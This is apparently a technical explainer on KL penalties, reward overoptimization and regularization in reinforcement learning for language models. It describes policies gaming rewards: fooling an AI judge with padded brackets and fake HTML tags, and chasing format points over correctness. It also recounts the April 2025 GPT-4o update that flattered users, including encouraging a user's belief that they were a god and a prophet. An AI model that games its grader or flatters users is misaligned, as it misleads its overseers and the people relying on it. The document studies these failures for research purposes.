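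Retesting is just as necessary when a second reward model is used to choose the checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint it scores highest favours checkpoints that happen to benefit from its mistakes. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with the same model on new prompts removes the luck that came from the first set of prompts, but checking for the model's mistakes requires a different judge.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

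A fresh test can still miss a bad checkpoint if it measures the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with almost anything users told it. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea.

According to Lambert's summary of the account OpenAI published the following month, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This reward outweighed the main ones during reinforcement learning. Lambert suspects that it was the easiest to increase.

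The update scored well on the offline benchmarks that OpenAI used to decide on a release, and users preferred it to the existing model in A/B tests, which also informed the decision. Expert testers noticed that its behaviour "felt off", but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

More A/B tests would probably not have changed the decision. The tests and the new reward both depended on what users liked in the moment, so they could miss the same problems, as can two reward models trained on halves of the same data. Of these signals, only the testers' unease pointed to the problem, and OpenAI had no measurement to compare it with. OpenAI rolled the update back on April 28, three days after releasing it.

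## Do the same settings behave alike when the reward comes from a rule or an AI judge?

The same settings behave only partly alike under the two kinds of reward. An AI judge behaves much like a learned reward model, and a policy trained against it without restraint can learn to fool it. A rule that checks answers is harder to fool, so a KL penalty may do more harm than good. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same school maths problems with each kind of reward. With a rule, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. With a small language model as the judge, it reached 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one.

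### What each kind of reward can miss

A rule-based reward usually comes from a short program that compares the final answer in a response with the known solution, or runs the model's code on tests. The program has to find the answer first, so developers often add points for format. In Ackermann and colleagues' school maths experiments, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and format earned up to 3: half a point for a whole number, half for matching tags, and one each for a strict and a looser layout check. A well-formatted wrong answer could therefore score higher than a badly formatted correct one. Without regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy focused too much on format and ended up less accurate.

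Rules can also check too little, as when a program confirms that a response meets a length requirement but not that it says anything useful. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the open Tülu 3 models, describes overoptimization on prompts with constraints of this kind. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI, combines rules, a trained reward model and a critique model to reward instruction following. Instruction following improved along with the reward for about 1,000 steps, with no clear sign of exploitation.

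An AI judge is a language model that grades responses. It can grade answers that a simple program cannot, such as proofs, but presentation can skew its scores. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the judge had the correct solution and still gave high scores to wrong answers padded with brackets and invented HTML tags.

### Lowering β when a rule sets the reward

The Tülu 3 team trained models with PPO on rule-based rewards, giving 10 points for a correct response and none for an incorrect one. They used three sets of prompts: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval). They tried β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on each set, and went as low as 0.001 on GSM8K.

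Training improved the test score on the target task in all three cases. Lowering β increased KL divergence, but on the two maths tasks the extra divergence did not reliably increase reward. Higher divergence usually lowered the average score across all benchmarks, and the drop was significant at large divergences. But in one comparison, the run with the largest divergence had the highest average.

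*Tulu 3* calls this drop overoptimization. Much of it looks more like an alignment tax, because the average over many abilities fell while the target task could still be improving. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, higher than the released model, but tended to do worse on other tasks. The team evaluated checkpoints every 100 steps and released one from before the end of the run.

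| Benchmark | Before rule-based training | Released 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Most of the safety loss came from one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), where the score fell from 69.7 to 62.0.

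A right-or-wrong reward helps explain why more divergence brought so little benefit. If the starting model answers a question correctly 84% of the time, dropping its wrong answers takes only ln(1/0.84), or 0.17 nats, of divergence. After that, the policy has no more reward to gain on that question, and any further divergence is a side effect. A learned reward model, by contrast, can nearly always give some other response a higher score.

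Here the penalty mainly discourages needless movement away from the starting model. At β = 0.05, the value used for the released 8B model, a response's log-ratio would have to reach 200 for the penalty to cancel the 10 points for being correct. The penalty therefore hardly affects whether the policy prefers right answers to wrong ones, but among correct answers it still favours those the starting model was likely to give.

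The learning rate also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter model used a lower rate, and its divergence stayed well below 1 nat. In early trials, a higher rate made divergence rise sharply and lowered the average score. The paper gives this model's β as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty contributed.

### Dropping the penalty, or setting it by domain

Several developers have since removed the penalty from reasoning training. GLM-4.5's reasoning stage used GRPO without it. The paper does not test this choice separately, but it stresses that programs can judge correctness precisely in mathematics, coding and science. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped the penalty to let the policy change more freely, even though its training combined rules with an AI judge for general chat. The paper reports no overoptimization or instability as a result.

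Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved on 13 of 17 benchmarks during reinforcement learning. IFEval rose from 75.9 to 88.2 and MMLU from 74.8 to 77.8. The largest falls were on a 2024 mathematics competition (74.6 to 71.6) and GPQA, a set of hard science questions (48.6 to 46.2). The training prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, so many of these benchmarks tested abilities the model was being trained on. We cannot tell whether the penalty would have prevented the losses, because there was no matching run that kept it.

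*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets the strength of the KL penalty by domain. It reports that different domains benefit from different strengths and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, but it gives no scores for this comparison. Reasoning and agent tasks received rule-based rewards, while a language model graded general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt.

The same paper identifies a problem with how GRPO commonly estimates the penalty. Let r be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The usual estimate for each sampled token is

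r − log r − 1

The slope of the KL penalty estimate with respect to the token's current log-probability is 1 − r, where r is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its current probability. If the token has become 1,000 times rarer than it was under the reference policy, the penalty pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. Just after sampling, this changes the weight to log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is the correct weight for KL divergence. The policy seldom samples such rare tokens, but when it does, the uncorrected estimate produces a very large update. Part of the benefit of removing the penalty elsewhere may have come from removing this noise, although nobody in these studies tested that.

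Two smaller studies give reasons not to drop the penalty by default. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which the only reward came at the end of a task. Without a penalty, error rose during training. The penalty in these runs measured distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so it limited the size of each update but not the policy's total movement. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items in screenshots, finds that results depend on β. Making the penalty stronger for responses with higher rewards gave a 1.8% gain over the best fixed β.

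### Are exploited rewards sharp peaks?

Ackermann and colleagues propose restraining the policy in another way. They argue that exploited responses often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the response would make its score collapse. Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect the reward.
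2. In a flat region, the policy rarely produces two very similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses have similar true quality, a large difference between their proxy rewards must be an error.

For example, suppose two nearly identical responses differ by at most 0.2 points in true reward but by more than 2 points in proxy reward. People would prefer the better one at most 55% of the time, while the reward model predicts at least 88%. The paper shows that the reward model's excess loss is at least twice the square of the gap between these two probabilities, multiplied by the share of such pairs. If they make up 10% of the policy's pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.02.

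Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. In practice, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to adjust the update. In the competition maths experiments, this raised the time for one policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

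The next table gives test accuracy on school maths. The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

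The KL penalty lowered accuracy with the rule and raised it with the judge, while gradient regularization was best in every column. The team did not tune β or the strength of gradient regularization for these tests, so a weaker KL penalty might have done less harm with the rule.

In the unregularized 0.5B run with a judge, the judge's scores rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient began to grow at about the time the exploitation started. Limiting the gradient also prevented most of the damage. This makes sharp peaks a more convincing explanation, since the timing alone would not show that they were the cause. A better judge also helped. Gradient regularization with a 1.5B judge took 84 minutes and matched an unregularized run with a 4B judge, which took 88 minutes.

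The evidence is more mixed for learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the results. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers. Every reinforcement learning run used early stopping.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
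| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Repeating the whole 1.5B pipeline twice more gave gradient regularization a lead of two to three points over the KL penalty each time.

The case for gradient regularization is weaker in summarization. The paper's main tests there compare reference resets with a fixed penalty, and gradient regularization appears only in side experiments with single runs. Its best win rate with a 1-billion-parameter model was 58.4%, which is lower than the 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets, if the figures are comparable.

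The theory assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, but text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious measure of distance. In mathematics, true quality may not vary smoothly either, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Gradient regularization could even favour a reward error that covers a broad, flat region, in which case a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. None of the trained models had more than 3 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at the scale of current systems.

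### Moving the reference policy

Reference resets give more direct evidence about the frontier. In the summarization runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference policy to the current policy every 200 steps. On a plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the original model, resets did better than every fixed β they tried.

Resets also beat keeping the original reference policy and lowering β, although the two methods should in theory lead to the same policies. The schedule divided β by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. The team's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region it has just reached, where the reward model has become more accurate, while a weaker penalty towards the original model does not.

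Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result has limited reach because their penalty used a fixed reference policy. In the summarization test, moving the reference policy gave more gold reward at the same divergence, so no choice of fixed β or stopping time could match it. A moving reference can shift the frontier of gold reward against divergence, on which a fixed β may only select a point.

The AlpacaFarm results challenge the finding that a fixed penalty does nothing early stopping could not. If that were true, the runs with and without the penalty should have ended up about equally good, but the penalised runs won by 4 to 9 points. This comparison is less careful than Gao and colleagues' because the team chose the best of several values of β, which gave the penalty more chances to do well, and did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence.

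Resets do not always help. On AlpacaFarm, they did slightly worse than a fixed penalty at 1.5 billion parameters and clearly worse at 3 billion. In the repeated 1.5-billion-parameter tests, they did better only with the most accurate reward model. They also made little difference to DPO, possibly because it has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit.

Huang and colleagues offer a second explanation, which suits rule-based rewards better because it treats the reward as correct. With REINFORCE, good responses can become extremely rare. Resets prevent this by allowing a strong penalty in every round while many small improvements add up. In the problem where REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps, the number PPO with resets needs grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the remaining shortfall in reward. The proof covers only simplified models whose underlying features stay fixed.

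Both accounts suggest training for many steps between resets. Ackermann and colleagues got a better trade-off with longer rounds, although rounds of 400 steps required too much compute. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before updating the policy that generates the data, which may be too few to make full use of each round.

### What carries over from learned reward models

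Training with a rule-based reward can still harm other abilities, since even a perfectly accurate maths rule doesn't measure safety or general knowledge. DeepSeek therefore trained reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, because training them one after another often causes forgetting. Kimi K2 used an extra loss on curated samples for a similar purpose. Some damage is unrelated to β. When GLM-4.5's developers began reinforcement learning with a shorter limit on response length, a test model lost some of its ability to reason at length and never fully recovered.

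The best length of training is less predictable. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model trained for 750 steps before its first release, then continued to 2,300, and its performance was still improving when the team ran out of computing time. A run this long would be risky with a fixed learned reward model. But early stopping can still be necessary when the reward comes from a rule. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on competition maths without regularization, accuracy fell between steps 250 and 1,000 in four of five difficulty groups, and only the easiest questions kept improving. They call this a form of reward hacking, but it may instead be interference between questions, since the rule was rewarding correctness and correctness fell.

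Values of β do not carry over from one setup to another. Lambert points out that PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so the same β can have different effects. The effect also depends on the scale of the reward. Tülu 3 gives 10 points for a correct answer, so β = 0.05 there is as weak relative to the reward as β = 0.005 with a 1-point reward.
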